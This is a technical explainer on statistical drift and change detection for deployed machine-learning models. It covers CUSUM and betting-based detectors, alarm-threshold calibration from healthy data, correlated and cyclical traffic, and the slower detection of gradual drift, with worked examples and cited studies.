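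A long healthy history slows this test down, because the running risk averages over all of it. Suppose the risk rises by 0.05 after 10,000 healthy steps and the tolerance is 0.02. After n more steps, the running risk has risen by

0.05n / (10,000 + n)

which exceeds 0.02 only when n is greater than 6,666. Even with perfect knowledge of the risk, the alarm has to wait that long, and statistical error adds to the delay. The wait grows in proportion to the history. With a label for every one of the 10,000 daily inputs, it would be 16 hours after one healthy day and 243 days after a healthy year. The test does what it was designed to do, since the average since release really is within the tolerance until then, but operators usually want to know about the model's current performance.

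### Starting a new bet at every step

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an obvious remedy, which is to start a separate test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Some test then has a short history whenever the change comes. Lorden showed that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the ARL0 is at least 1/δ. With δ = 5%, this guarantees an ARL0 of only 20 steps. Guaranteeing an ARL0 of one year in the running example, or 36,500 batches, requires δ = 1/36,500.

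Shin and colleagues develop this idea into what they call e-detectors. At every step, a new gambler arrives with a stake of 1 and starts betting. If Lₜ now stands for the factor by which the bets of step t multiply a gambler's wealth, the total wealth of all gamblers is

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with bets in place of likelihood ratios. Replacing Mₜ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₜ₋₁ and 1 gives a CUSUM, which tracks only the richest gambler's wealth. With the same threshold, the Shiryaev-Roberts version, which adds up all the gamblers' wealth, never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it when operators can't compute a sharper threshold for the CUSUM from healthy data.

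The guarantee changes because the gamblers keep bringing in new money. By step t, they have brought in t units, and fair bets do not increase the expected total. The total is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the expected number of steps until a false alarm (ARL0) must also be at least 1/α. The total will eventually pass any fixed threshold, even on a healthy stream. The six scores in the table take the total to 24.2, above the threshold of 20, while the gambler who started at the beginning has only 5.56. But an alarm at 20 guarantees only an ARL0 of at least 20 scores.

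In the running example, starting one new gambler per batch and setting the threshold at 36,500 guarantees an ARL0 of at least a year. Detecting the new input type at 5% of traffic then takes about ln(36,500)/0.5 = 21 batches. The CUSUM with an ARL0 of one year took 18, but its threshold assumed a normal distribution. Waiting three more batches seems worthwhile for a guarantee that holds for any distribution with the right mean.

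Shin and colleagues point out that the stricter limit holds again if all the gamblers share a single initial stake, but that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change begins. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build a detector this way. The gambler who starts at step s receives a share of about 0.69/(s × ln²s), and the shares add up to 1. Until step s, that share stays in cash and loses nothing. Late gamblers start with very little, but their stake affects the delay only through its logarithm.

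The table compares the approaches when the new input type makes up 5% of traffic. All the gamblers use the best bet size, and the calculation assumes their log wealth rises by exactly 0.5 per changed batch.

| Change begins after | One gambler, at most 5% ever | Shared stake, at most 5% ever | New stake every batch, ARL0 of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 106 batches | 22 batches | 21 batches |
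| 1 year | about 36,500 batches | 37 batches | 21 batches |
| 10 years | about 365,000 batches | 43 batches | 21 batches |

With a shared stake, a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% takes 16 batches longer, or roughly four hours of traffic, to detect a change a year into deployment than one that allows about one false alarm a year. Liu and colleagues prove that some growth in this delay over time is unavoidable. For every large t, any method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α has an expected delay at least of order ln(t/α)/D for some change between steps t and 2t. Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the change, and the result holds even for a method that knows both distributions.

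### Betting on ranks

A martingale is the wealth from a series of fair bets. In a conformal test martingale, the bets are on the ranks of the scores, so the healthy mean does not have to be known. Each new score gets a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are higher, with ties broken at random. The hypothesis of no change is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Under this hypothesis, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

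Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the betting factor

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, and −1 bets on unusually high scores. A score that only 5% of the earlier ones exceed has a p of about 0.05 and multiplies the stake by 1.45. No score can multiply it by more than 1.5, so the wealth needs at least eight scores to reach 20.

The standard version adds every new score to the reference, which can hide a change, as other moving references do. It cannot detect a change present from the start, because the changed data are exchangeable among themselves. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and only a small fraction of 50 runs detected it, even when 100 healthy observations came before the shift.

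Keeping the reference fixed avoids this, but the ranks are then no longer independent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive exactly how they depend on each other. A reference of n scores divides the scale into n + 1 gaps. On healthy data, the next score falls into a given gap with probability

(1 + number of earlier live scores in that gap) / (n + t)

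where t is the number of the new score. With four reference scores there are five gaps, and the first live score falls into each with a probability of 1/5. If it lands in the top gap, the probability that the second does too is 2/6, because the top gap has turned out to be a little wider than it might have been. A gambler who could still bet at odds of 1/5 would make money on healthy data.

Kuang and Xia use the correct odds, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α for any distribution. But these odds gradually change as live data arrive. If the distribution has changed from the start, the average gain from a unit bet shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it has halved once there are as many live scores as reference scores. They also prove that a reference of fixed size limits the detection power of every method whose guarantee holds for all distributions.

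Bets on whether ranks are high or low miss a change that spreads the scores out in both directions. Kuang and Xia add a second bet, on the distance from the middle rank, and average the wealth from the two. The average is at least half the wealth from the better bet, so its logarithm is at most ln 2 below that bet's. *Betting on Moments* (2026) extends the simple rank bet, a polynomial of degree one, to other polynomials. In a test on wine data where red wines followed white ones, a detector from this family had a shorter median delay than the simple bet.

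Any method that tests for exchangeability also reacts to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues address this by weighting the earlier data. If young patients become twice as common, for example, the earlier scores of young patients count double. The p-values stay evenly spread as long as the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. An alarm then means that this relation has changed or that the weights no longer fit. The method's main martingale needs labels. A companion martingale looks only at the inputs and starts the weighting when they change. It also helps to find the cause of an alarm, because if only the main martingale raises one, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. A correction to the paper adds the condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Without this condition,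 the weighted p-values may not be independent.

The table compares the two kinds of limit by the average delay in the experiments, in observations, before each method detected a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The weighted martingale appears once with a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm and once as a Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with an ARL0 of 20,000. The other columns show the corresponding methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

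| Data set | Martingale, 1% ever | Martingale, ARL0 of 20,000 | Running risk, 1% ever | Running risk, ARL0 of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 102 | 537 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 156 | 603 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 143 | 803 | 193 |

Under the stricter limit, the martingale needs only 14 to 34 more observations to raise an alarm, while the running-risk test needs several hundred more. Most of the martingale's advantage disappears once both methods restart.

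### Results on classifier entropy

*WATCH* and the running-risk test use labels, but the same bets also work on scores computed without labels. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) applies them to the entropy of a classifier's predictions. It converts each entropy to its rank u among entropies from held-out healthy data and bets with the factor 1 + ε(u − 0.5). It uses the bets mainly to adapt the classifier to the new data.

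Liu and colleagues use entropy for a pure alarm. They fed an image classifier clean photographs, then photographs with one of 15 kinds of severe corruption, and limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. They mainly compared their detector with a 2026 method by Shaer and colleagues, which also uses a fixed reference. The older method charges the gambler a tax on every bet to cover possible error in the reference, and it adjusts the bet size gradually. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the change, its median delay was 245 images. Liu and colleagues' detector with a shared stake, which charges the same tax, had a median delay of 51. It detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the older method detected none in that time.

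Simulated scores showed the effect of the healthy history more directly. As the healthy period grew from 0 to 4,000 scores, the older method's median delay in detecting one size of change rose from 24 to 216 scores. The new detector's delay rose by only two to four scores each time the healthy period became e (about 2.7) times longer. All the methods kept their false-alarm rates below 5% except a standard conformal martingale with a growing reference, which reached 10% with 4,000 reference images.

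Another way to improve the bets is to learn what the change looks like. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) estimates when a change began, trains a classifier to tell the data before that point from the data after it, and uses the classifier's output to bet. This method needs an initial period without bets because the classifier has no data to learn from at first.

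The 8,000 clean images are less than a day of traffic in the running example, so the experiment provides little evidence about months of monitoring. The shared-stake detector would also be difficult to run on every score for that long, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of steps.

The changes in the experiment were also very large, since every image after the change was corrupted. A smaller change might not exceed the allowance for error in the reference scores. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, that allowance is √[ln(40)/2,000], or 0.043 on the scale of ranks from 0 to 1. An input type that makes up 5% of traffic can raise the mean rank by at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A constant bet on that increase would therefore lose money on average, however long the monitor ran. The reference would need at least 3,000 scores before such a bet could make money on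 average, and many more for a fast alarm.

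## How should the alarm threshold be set from real data?

The threshold should be based on how many false alarms the team can investigate in a year. The ARL0 is the number of decisions the monitor makes in a year divided by that number. In the running example, a monitor that checks every batch makes 36,500 decisions a year, so a team that can investigate four false alarms a year needs an ARL0 of 9,125 batches. By the ARL approximation used earlier, this requires a CUSUM threshold of about 7.3, and the chart then detects the new input type in about 15 batches when it makes up 5% of traffic.

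ARL0 is measured in steps, so the team needs to know how long a step lasts to interpret it. The earlier CUSUM with an ARL0 of 938 gives a false alarm every 9.4 days on average if it checks each batch, but more than ten a day if it checks each of the 10,000 daily inputs with the same settings. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that people may trust a detector only if it averages 5,000 observations between false alarms, not 100, but at 10,000 checks a day that would still mean two false alarms a day.

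Operators can check every input if they set the allowance and threshold for single scores. The new input type raises the mean of single scores by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the allowance should be 0.05. An ARL0 of one year then requires a threshold of about 97. The average delay is 1,760 inputs, or 17.6 batches, which is the same as for the per-batch chart with the same ARL0, so checking more often does not detect a change this small any sooner.

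A conventional threshold can give a false-alarm rate far from the intended one. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring census data without drift, using the population stability index, which compares two histograms. At the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, 50 inputs a day produced an alarm on all 30 days, 150 on about 12 days, 200 on fewer than two, and 300 on none. The study used only five random repetitions, but the pattern makes sense because small samples give noisy histograms and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that.

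### Simulating the whole monitor

Formulas for ARL0 assume independent batches that follow a bell curve. Simulation can replace both assumptions with the team's own healthy data:

1. Cut the reference period into blocks of consecutive data, such as whole days.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial healthy stream one year long.
3. Run the complete monitor on this stream, including any transformation of the scores, and record the highest value the CUSUM reaches.
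4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

To allow a 5% chance of a false alarm within a year, the team picks the threshold that 50 of the 1,000 yearly maxima exceed. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) set a threshold this way, from simulated maxima, for a chart of patient survival. To reach a chosen ARL0 instead, the team runs each stream until the alarm sounds and adjusts the threshold until the average time to an alarm matches that ARL0. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 3% of the average.

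Resampling the scores in blocks keeps neighbouring inputs together. Shuffling single scores would destroy any correlation between neighbours, along with the daily cycle, and would usually make the threshold too low. Blocks of whole days preserve a daily cycle, but preserving a weekly cycle requires blocks of whole weeks or a rule that Mondays can only be replaced with other Mondays.

A thousand artificial years made from 30 real days contain only those 30 days in different orders, so simulation cannot supply a kind of bad day that the reference period lacks. This matters more for a single-batch limit than for a CUSUM. A single-batch limit with one false alarm a year depends on the most extreme batch in 36,500. Wu and Apley (2025), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, estimate that reading a limit directly from healthy data takes at least 10,000 observations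 for a false-alarm rate of 0.001, which leaves about ten observations beyond the limit. Leaving ten beyond the limit at a rate of one in 36,500 would take ten years of healthy batches. A CUSUM can work with less data because its alarms mostly come from runs of moderately high batches, which a shorter record also contains.

Checking the result against real healthy data takes even longer. If false alarms arrive at random, a period with no false alarms shows with 95% confidence only that the ARL0 is at least a third of that period. Confirming an ARL0 of at least one year would therefore take three years without a false alarm.

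Calibration can also show that a detector has no usable threshold. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several detectors on streams without change to try to eliminate false alarms. DDM and EDDM, which monitor a classifier's errors, raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page-Hinkley test stopped raising them only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one standard set of artificial streams.

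### Keeping the false-alarm rate constant

Overlapping windows tend to give similar results, so a fixed threshold does not give a constant false-alarm risk. The risk is highest at the first full window and falls once that window has passed without an alarm, so the true ARL0 (the average time to a false alarm) is longer than intended.

Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, correct this by setting a separate threshold for each of the first W windows, where W is the window length. They draw 2W − 1 inputs at random from the healthy sample as a miniature stream and compare each of its W windows with the remaining healthy inputs. They repeat this many thousands of times. For an ARL0 of 5,000, the first threshold is the value that one miniature stream in 5,000 exceeds in its first window. They discard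 the streams that exceeded it, set the second threshold in the same way from the remaining streams, and continue through window W. After W windows the conditions stop changing, so the last threshold is used for the rest of the deployment.

The result is memoryless, meaning that if no alarm has sounded yet, the chance of a false alarm at the next step is the same on the first day as after a year. The change-point model has the same property. An alarm in the first week therefore deserves as much attention as a later one.

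In tests with 1,000 healthy reference points and target ARL0s from 128 to 1,024, the actual averages missed their targets by about 1%, compared with roughly 20 to 25% for two earlier methods. At equal false-alarm rates, the better-calibrated detectors were no slower to detect changes. Cobb and colleagues also tested tissue scans from three hospitals, using 20,000 reference scans and a target of 5,000. The actual average was 4,949, and scans from a fourth hospital triggered an alarm after about 53 scans. However, all these streams were independent draws. The method picks single inputs at random from the reference data, so it does not account for correlation in real traffic.

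### Errors in the baseline

Models are more confident on their training examples, so a baseline taken from those examples is too low. Suppose the mean uncertainty score is 0.085 on the training data and 0.10 on healthy live data. Healthy batches then average one standard deviation above the baseline, and a CUSUM designed for one false alarm a year raises one about every 18 batches.

Wu and Apley face the same problem with a different quantity, the Fisher score, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Computing it requires the true label. Fitting the model makes the score's average exactly zero over the training data, but not over new data from the same source. An earlier method therefore fitted the model on one part of the data and used the rest to set the limit of an EWMA chart, which left less data for training.

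Their 2025 method uses all the data both to train the model and to set the alarm limits. It draws a random sample with replacement from the training data, equal in size to the original, and fits a new model to it. On average this leaves out 36.8% of the examples, which serve as future data. The method computes their Fisher scores, draws many artificial streams from those scores, runs the EWMA on each stream, and sets a separate limit for each time step. It repeats this with 100 refitted models. Because the left-out set is small, its mean varies, and the method must correct for this extra variance by scaling. Without that correction, the limits were far too high and the chart lost sensitivity.

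With 2,000 training examples and a target rate of 0.001, the new limits kept the share of healthy observations above the limit close to 0.001, compared with more than 0.06 for the earlier method. Neighbouring EWMA values are nearly equal, so exceedances come in clusters, and a rate of 0.001 does not imply an ARL0 of 1,000. The same scheme should also work for uncertainty scores if the team can train the model 100 times and the live data resemble the training data.

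A separate healthy sample avoids the bias of training data, but its mean still has random error. The mean of one reference day has a standard deviation of 0.0015, a tenth of the standard deviation of a batch mean. The table shows how an error of that size affects a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8.65 when the true healthy mean is 0.1000.

| Estimated healthy mean | Average healthy z | Time between false alarms | Delay for the new type at 5% |
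|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0985 | +0.1 | 80 days | 15 batches |
| 0.1000 | 0 | 1 year | 18 batches |
| 0.1015 | −0.1 | 5 years | 21 batches |

An error too small to notice on a plot makes false alarms more than four times as frequent. The effect is larger when false alarms are meant to be rarer. At the lower threshold of h = 5, the same error makes them only 2.3 times as frequent. With 30 reference days, an error of typical size shortens the average time between false alarms from the intended year to about 276 days.

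Errors in the standard deviation matter as much as errors in the mean. If the true standard deviation is 10% higher than the estimate, the time between false alarms falls from a year to 89 days. An estimate from one day's 100 batch means has a typical error of 7%, so a 10% error is not rare. If the estimated mean is also 0.0015 too low, the time falls to 27 days.

Averaging over the possible errors can hide frequent false alarms. A team with the baseline in the table's first row gets a false alarm every 80 days, but the average of the first and last rows is about 2.6 years, which is better than the target. Gandy and Kvaløy point out that corrections aimed at this overall average can lower the threshold and make short ARL0s more common.

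They aim instead for a threshold that meets the target for, say, 90% of possible reference samples. Their method treats the actual reference sample as if it were the full population and draws a new sample of the same size from it, with replacement. It then computes the threshold someone would choose from the new sample alone and the threshold they would actually need to meet the target. After many repetitions, the gaps between these two thresholds are used to decide how much to add to the threshold computed from the actual sample.

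In simulations with 50 past observations and a target ARL0 of 100, the ordinary threshold gave an ARL0 below 50 in more than a fifth of cases. The adjusted threshold reached the target in about 90% of cases, with only slightly slower detection. Drawing from the observed data also protected against assuming the wrong distribution, unlike a version based on the normal distribution. But the method draws observations one at a time, so for correlated traffic a team would have to draw blocks here too.

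### Correlated inputs

One customer may send a burst of similar requests, so a batch with a high mean is often followed by another. Suppose each standardised batch mean z equals half the previous one plus independent noise, and z has an overall standard deviation of 1. The histogram of batch means doesn't reveal that high values come in runs, but a CUSUM adds them up. By a rough calculation, the chart designed for one false alarm a year would raise one every two or three days.

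One remedy is to chart residuals, the part of each batch mean that the previous one does not predict:

eₜ = zₜ − 0.5zₜ₋₁

These residuals are independent, so the usual formulas apply again, but the signal is weaker. A lasting rise of 1 in z raises each residual after the first by only 0.5, or 0.58 of the residual's standard deviation. With an ARL0 of one year and the allowance set to match this smaller shift, the detection delay grows from 18 batches to about 46. Keeping the original chart and raising its threshold by block simulation gives roughly the same delay. Both methods are slower because correlated batches carry less information than independent ones.

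### Daily and weekly cycles

A regular daily cycle can look like a change. Suppose harder inputs arrive in the evening, and the healthy mean follows a smooth daily wave between 0.085 and 0.115. The average z is then above the allowance of 0.5 for a third of the day. The CUSUM climbs by about 11 in those hours, past the threshold of 8.65, so it raises a false alarm on most healthy days.

It is better to subtract the expected mean for the time of the week than to widen the limits until the evening batches fall inside them, which would make the chart insensitive for the rest of the day. But operators have to estimate that mean too. If they use eight weeks of data and estimate each of the week's 700 batch slots separately, each slot mean is based on eight batches. That adds an eighth to the variance of z and increases false alarms from once a year to once every 147 days. A smoother model, such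 as one mean for each hour plus an adjustment for each weekday, needs far fewer estimates and adds much less noise.

Another option is to use separate charts for weekdays and weekends when the two have little in common. Each chart then needs its own reference data and a share of the allowed false alarms. A weekend chart also can't detect a change that starts on a Monday until Saturday.

### Changes in the traffic mix

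The mean score can rise although the model has become no less certain about any kind of input. Suppose 80% of the inputs come from established customers, with a mean score of 0.08, and 20% from new customers, with a mean of 0.18. The overall mean is 0.10. After an advertising campaign, new customers make up 35%, and the overall mean becomes

0.65 × 0.08 + 0.35 × 0.18 = 0.115

which is the same shift as the one the CUSUM is designed to catch. If the team considers such a change normal, it can subtract each group's own healthy mean before charting. Gandy and Kvaløy do this more generally with a regression that predicts each value from known features of the case, such as a patient's age, and chart what the regression leaves unexplained. The adjusted chart ignores the campaign entirely. Since new customers are harder to classify, however, the model may well be making more mistakes, so the team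 should track the mix on a separate chart.

Limits can also adapt to the inputs as they arrive. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) study hospital models whose warnings lead doctors to treat patients, which changes the outcomes the models predicted. Their monitor uses only untreated patients, and the mix of those patients shifts as doctors come to trust the model. At each step, the method keeps the inputs seen so far, simulates many sets of outcomes for them as if the model were still working properly, and runs its CUSUM on each set. It then chooses the limit so that the total chance of a false alarm follows a schedule fixed in advance. A change in the patient mix therefore changes both the limit and the statistic. The method also allows for an estimated baseline by comparing each patient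 with an estimate that uses only earlier patients.

Feng and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm sounded in late 2020. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed its mix of patients, so a real change is plausible, but one run can't confirm it. The method needs outcome labels. A similar method for uncertainty scores would simulate healthy scores for the inputs actually seen, which requires a good model of how scores depend on the kind of input.

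### Many charts at once

A single chart of all traffic can miss a change that affects only one class or site. Suppose each of ten classes has its own chart, a tenth of the predictions and the same distribution of healthy scores. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, each chart needs an ARL0 of ten years. At ten batches a day per class, that is again 36,500 batches, so the threshold is still 8.65, but each batch takes ten times as long to fill.

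| Change | One chart for all traffic | One class's chart |
|---|---|---|
| New type at 5% of traffic, spread evenly over the classes | 4 hours | 42 hours |
| 100 new inputs a day, all assigned to one class | 20 days | 16 hours |

When the change is spread evenly across the classes, the first of the ten class charts to raise an alarm would do so in less than 42 hours, but the pooled chart would usually raise one even sooner. It makes sense to run both kinds and divide the allowed false alarms between them, because halving a chart's share delays its detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about 1.4 batches.

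*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) distinguishes several ways of counting errors across many charts. An annual budget limits the per-family error rate, which is the expected number of false detections. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one reported change is false. A Bonferroni correction across charts controls this rate over a fixed period. Singh claims that such a correction across 14 input features substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show identical counts with and without it.

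The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported changes that are false. It suits a company with hundreds of sites, which might accept two false reports among 20. Over a long deployment, however, keeping this rate low at all times conflicts with a finite ARL0. Even if nothing ever changes, a chart with a finite ARL0 eventually raises an alarm, and at that moment every reported change is false. Keeping the rate low therefore requires thresholds that rise as monitoring continues. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* explains that late changes can then take very long to detect because the threshold is high.

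To avoid this, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* proposes "error over patience", which weighs the errors against how long the monitoring has run. One of its methods builds on e-detectors, the betting-based alarms described earlier, and lowers the alarm threshold when several charts show strong evidence. With ten charts and a base threshold of 36,500, a class that stands out alone needs evidence of 365,000. If two classes stand out, each needs 182,500, and if all ten do, each needs 36,500. If the logarithm of the evidence grows by 0.5 per batch, it reaches the highest of these thresholds less than five batches after the lowest.

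## Why is slow drift harder to detect than abrupt change?

Slow drift is harder to detect because its early stages hardly differ from normal traffic. Suppose the new input type in the running example does not jump to 5% of traffic but grows to that share steadily over 30 days. The batch mean then rises by 0.015, or one batch standard deviation, over 3,000 batches. The standardised mean z rises by

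s = 1/3,000 ≈ 0.00033 per batch

KL divergence measures how much evidence of change a batch provides, and it equals half the square of the rise in z. After an abrupt change of one standard deviation, each batch provides 0.5. At the end of the ramp's third day, z has risen by 0.1 and a batch provides 0.005, so it takes 100 such batches to match one batch from the abrupt change. The calculations below assume that the ramp continues at the same rate after day 30 if no alarm has sounded.

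### A CUSUM on a steady ramp

Without noise, the CUSUM's path is easy to calculate. At batch t of the ramp, z equals st. The sum stays at zero until z passes the allowance k, which takes k/s batches. From then on, each batch adds s more than the one before, so after u further batches the sum is su²/2. It reaches the threshold h when u = √(2h/s), which gives

delay ≈ k/s + √(2h/s)

For the chart with k = 0.5, h = 8.65 and an ARL0 of one year, the noise-free delay is 1,500 + 228, or about 1,730 batches. The first 1,500 batches are the wait for z to reach the allowance k. A chart with k = 0.1 needs a threshold h of about 32 for the same ARL0, and its noise-free delay is 300 + 438, or about 740 batches.

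Noise makes both alarms fire earlier than the noise-free formula predicts. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, the help page of a statistics package, reproduces a published table of average delays. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5.62 and an ARL0 of about 1,730 steps, the average delay is 412 steps when z rises by 0.0005 per step, while the noise-free formula gives 1,150. When z rises by 0.1 per step, the two figures are close, at 14.7 and 15.6 steps.

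The difference is large on slow ramps because the alarm rate rises long before z reaches the allowance. With k = 0.5 and h = 8.65, a stream whose z stays at 0.25 triggers an alarm about every ten days instead of once a year. A slow ramp spends many days at such levels, so random variation usually pushes the sum over the threshold before average batches alone would.

To estimate the delay with noise, one can treat each short stretch of the ramp as a stable stream and take its alarm rate from Siegmund's formula. For the published chart, this method gives 413 steps, almost exactly the value in the table. For the running example, it gives:

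| CUSUM settings (ARL0 of one year) | Ramp, without noise | Ramp, with noise | Abrupt rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 8.65 | 1,730 batches | 1,000 batches | 18 batches |
| k = 0.25, h = 15.7 | 1,060 batches | 750 batches | 22 batches |
| k = 0.1, h = 32 | 740 batches | 600 batches | 36 batches |

The usual chart detects the abrupt change in about four hours and the ramp in ten days. Reducing k to 0.1 detects the ramp four days sooner and the abrupt change about four hours later. Lowering k further, to 0.05, helps little, because the noise-free delay on the ramp is still about 700 batches and the delay for the abrupt change grows to 55.

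A small allowance also makes the chart much more sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the estimated healthy mean is 0.0015 too low, the ARL0 falls from a year to 80 days for the chart with k = 0.5, and to 11 days for the chart with k = 0.1. Even with 30 reference days, a typical error shortens the ARL0 of the chart with k = 0.1 to about 160 days. A chart for slow drift therefore needs a longer reference period than a chart for abrupt change, and that period must include any slow movement that the operators consider harmless, such as a seasonal pattern.

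Slow drift also makes the CUSUM's estimate of when the change began too late. The last reset to zero is a good estimate of the start of an abrupt change. On the ramp, the chart with k = 0.5 keeps resetting while z is below the allowance, so the last reset typically comes less than a day before the alarm. Investigators who check only that day's software updates could miss a cause that began ten days earlier.

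### Control charts compared under a linear trend

Statisticians in industrial quality control studied this problem long before machine-learning monitors existed, because tools wear down gradually. In *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, Bissell (1984) noted that the behaviour of charts after a sudden step was already well documented, but that real faults often develop gradually. The paper evaluated several well-known procedures under a steady trend. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, extended the comparison to CUSUMs, EWMAs, and Shewhart charts with and without extra run rules.

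The table gives average delays, in steps, for six charts that all have an ARL0 of about 1,730. The CUSUM values come from the same published table as before, and the EWMA values come from Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*.

| Rise in z per step | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.11 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
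| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 317 | 377 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.63 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.43 |

Charts with a long memory (a small k or λ) detect slow drift faster than charts with a short memory, but the order reverses at slopes of about 0.05 to 0.1 per step, where z rises by a full standard deviation in 10 to 20 steps. Aerne and colleagues found the same pattern for two-sided EWMAs. With an ARL0 of 465, an EWMA with a λ of 0.133 took 77 steps to detect a slope of 0.0056, compared with 103 for a λ of 0.5. On a slope of 1, the EWMA with the larger λ was slightly faster.

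The EWMA detects drift on the slowest slope slightly sooner than the CUSUM, but each chart in this comparison starts at zero when the drift begins, and an EWMA that had fallen below zero would be slower. In F. F. Gan's 1992 values for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8, also on Knoth's page, the delay grows from 15 steps at a slope of 0.1 per step to 52 at 0.01, 187 at 0.001 and 475 at 0.0001.

The Shewhart chart is much slower to detect the ramp because it judges each batch without using earlier ones. In the running example, an ARL0 of one year requires a single-batch limit of 4.03 standard deviations. With that limit, the chart takes about 26 days on average to detect the ramp, compared with ten days for the CUSUM with k = 0.5.

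Some charts adjust the weight they give to past data as new data arrive. *Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* computes detection delays for one family of these charts, and the adaptive charts do better in its comparisons. Operators can calculate figures for their own settings with the package documented in CRAN's *Statistical Process Control* (2025), which covers both CUSUMs and EWMAs under drift. The calculations assume independent, normally distributed data, so they have the same weaknesses as the formulas used here.

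### The shortest possible delay

Lorden's bound, log(ARL0)/D, assumes that every batch after the change supplies the same evidence D. Liang and colleagues extend the theory to changes that keep developing. Let g(n) be the total KL divergence of the first n batches after the change begins. As false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a worst-case delay much shorter than the n that solves

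g(n) = log(ARL0)

For an abrupt change, g(n) is nD, which gives Lorden's bound again. On the ramp, batch i supplies (si)²/2, so g(n) is about s²n³/6, and the delay is

n ≈ [6 log(ARL0) / s²]^(1/3)

For an ARL0 of one year, this comes to about 830 batches, more than the 600 that the CUSUM with k = 0.1 takes. The theorem still holds, because it describes the limit as false alarms become extremely rare. At one false alarm a year, it matters a great deal that a detector for slow ramps has far fewer independent chances of a false alarm than there are batches, since two ramps that start a few batches apart produce almost the same evidence.

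The formula is more useful for showing how delay depends on slope. Halving the slope makes the delay about 1.6 times as long, whereas halving the size of an abrupt change makes it about four times as long. The published values roughly agree. For the CUSUM with k = 0.25, reducing the slope from 0.005 to 0.001 lengthened the delay from 86.6 to 231 steps, a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.9 from the formula.

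A detector that reaches this bound has to know the shape of the drift, and it cannot use the simple running sum. In an ordinary CUSUM, once one possible starting point for the change fits the data less well than another, it never becomes the best fit again. Liang and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the change grows over time. In their example, the mean grows exponentially and the first three observations are 1, 0 and 10. After two observations, a change at the second is more likely than a change at the first. The third observation is so large that the earlier start becomes more likely, because it allows more time for growth.

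Their detector therefore keeps a window of recent observations and compares all the possible starting points within it. The window has to be longer than the expected delay, so for this ramp it would hold perhaps 1,000 batch means, which is easy to store. A second version searches over possible growth speeds when the speed is unknown. In simulations of exponential growth, it detected the change nearly as quickly as the version that was given the speed.

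Liang and colleagues also applied the second version to daily COVID-19 cases in three US areas, starting on 15 June 2021, when case numbers were flat. The statistic stayed near zero, then rose almost vertically and crossed the threshold around late July in all three areas. But an epidemic wave grows exponentially, so evidence of it accumulates far faster than evidence of a linear ramp. The theory also covers changes that fade. They can still be detected if the evidence per batch falls slowly enough, but the guarantee fails if that evidence falls in proportion to 1/n, because total evidence then grows only as fast as log n.

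### Drift that levels off

Many drifts level off. For example, the new input type might grow to 1.25% of traffic and stay there, which raises z by 0.25. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, study changes that approach a steady value. They prove that, when false alarms are very rare, a CUSUM's delay depends on that final value and not on the path towards it. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold if the final value is above the allowance, and exponentially with the threshold if it is below.

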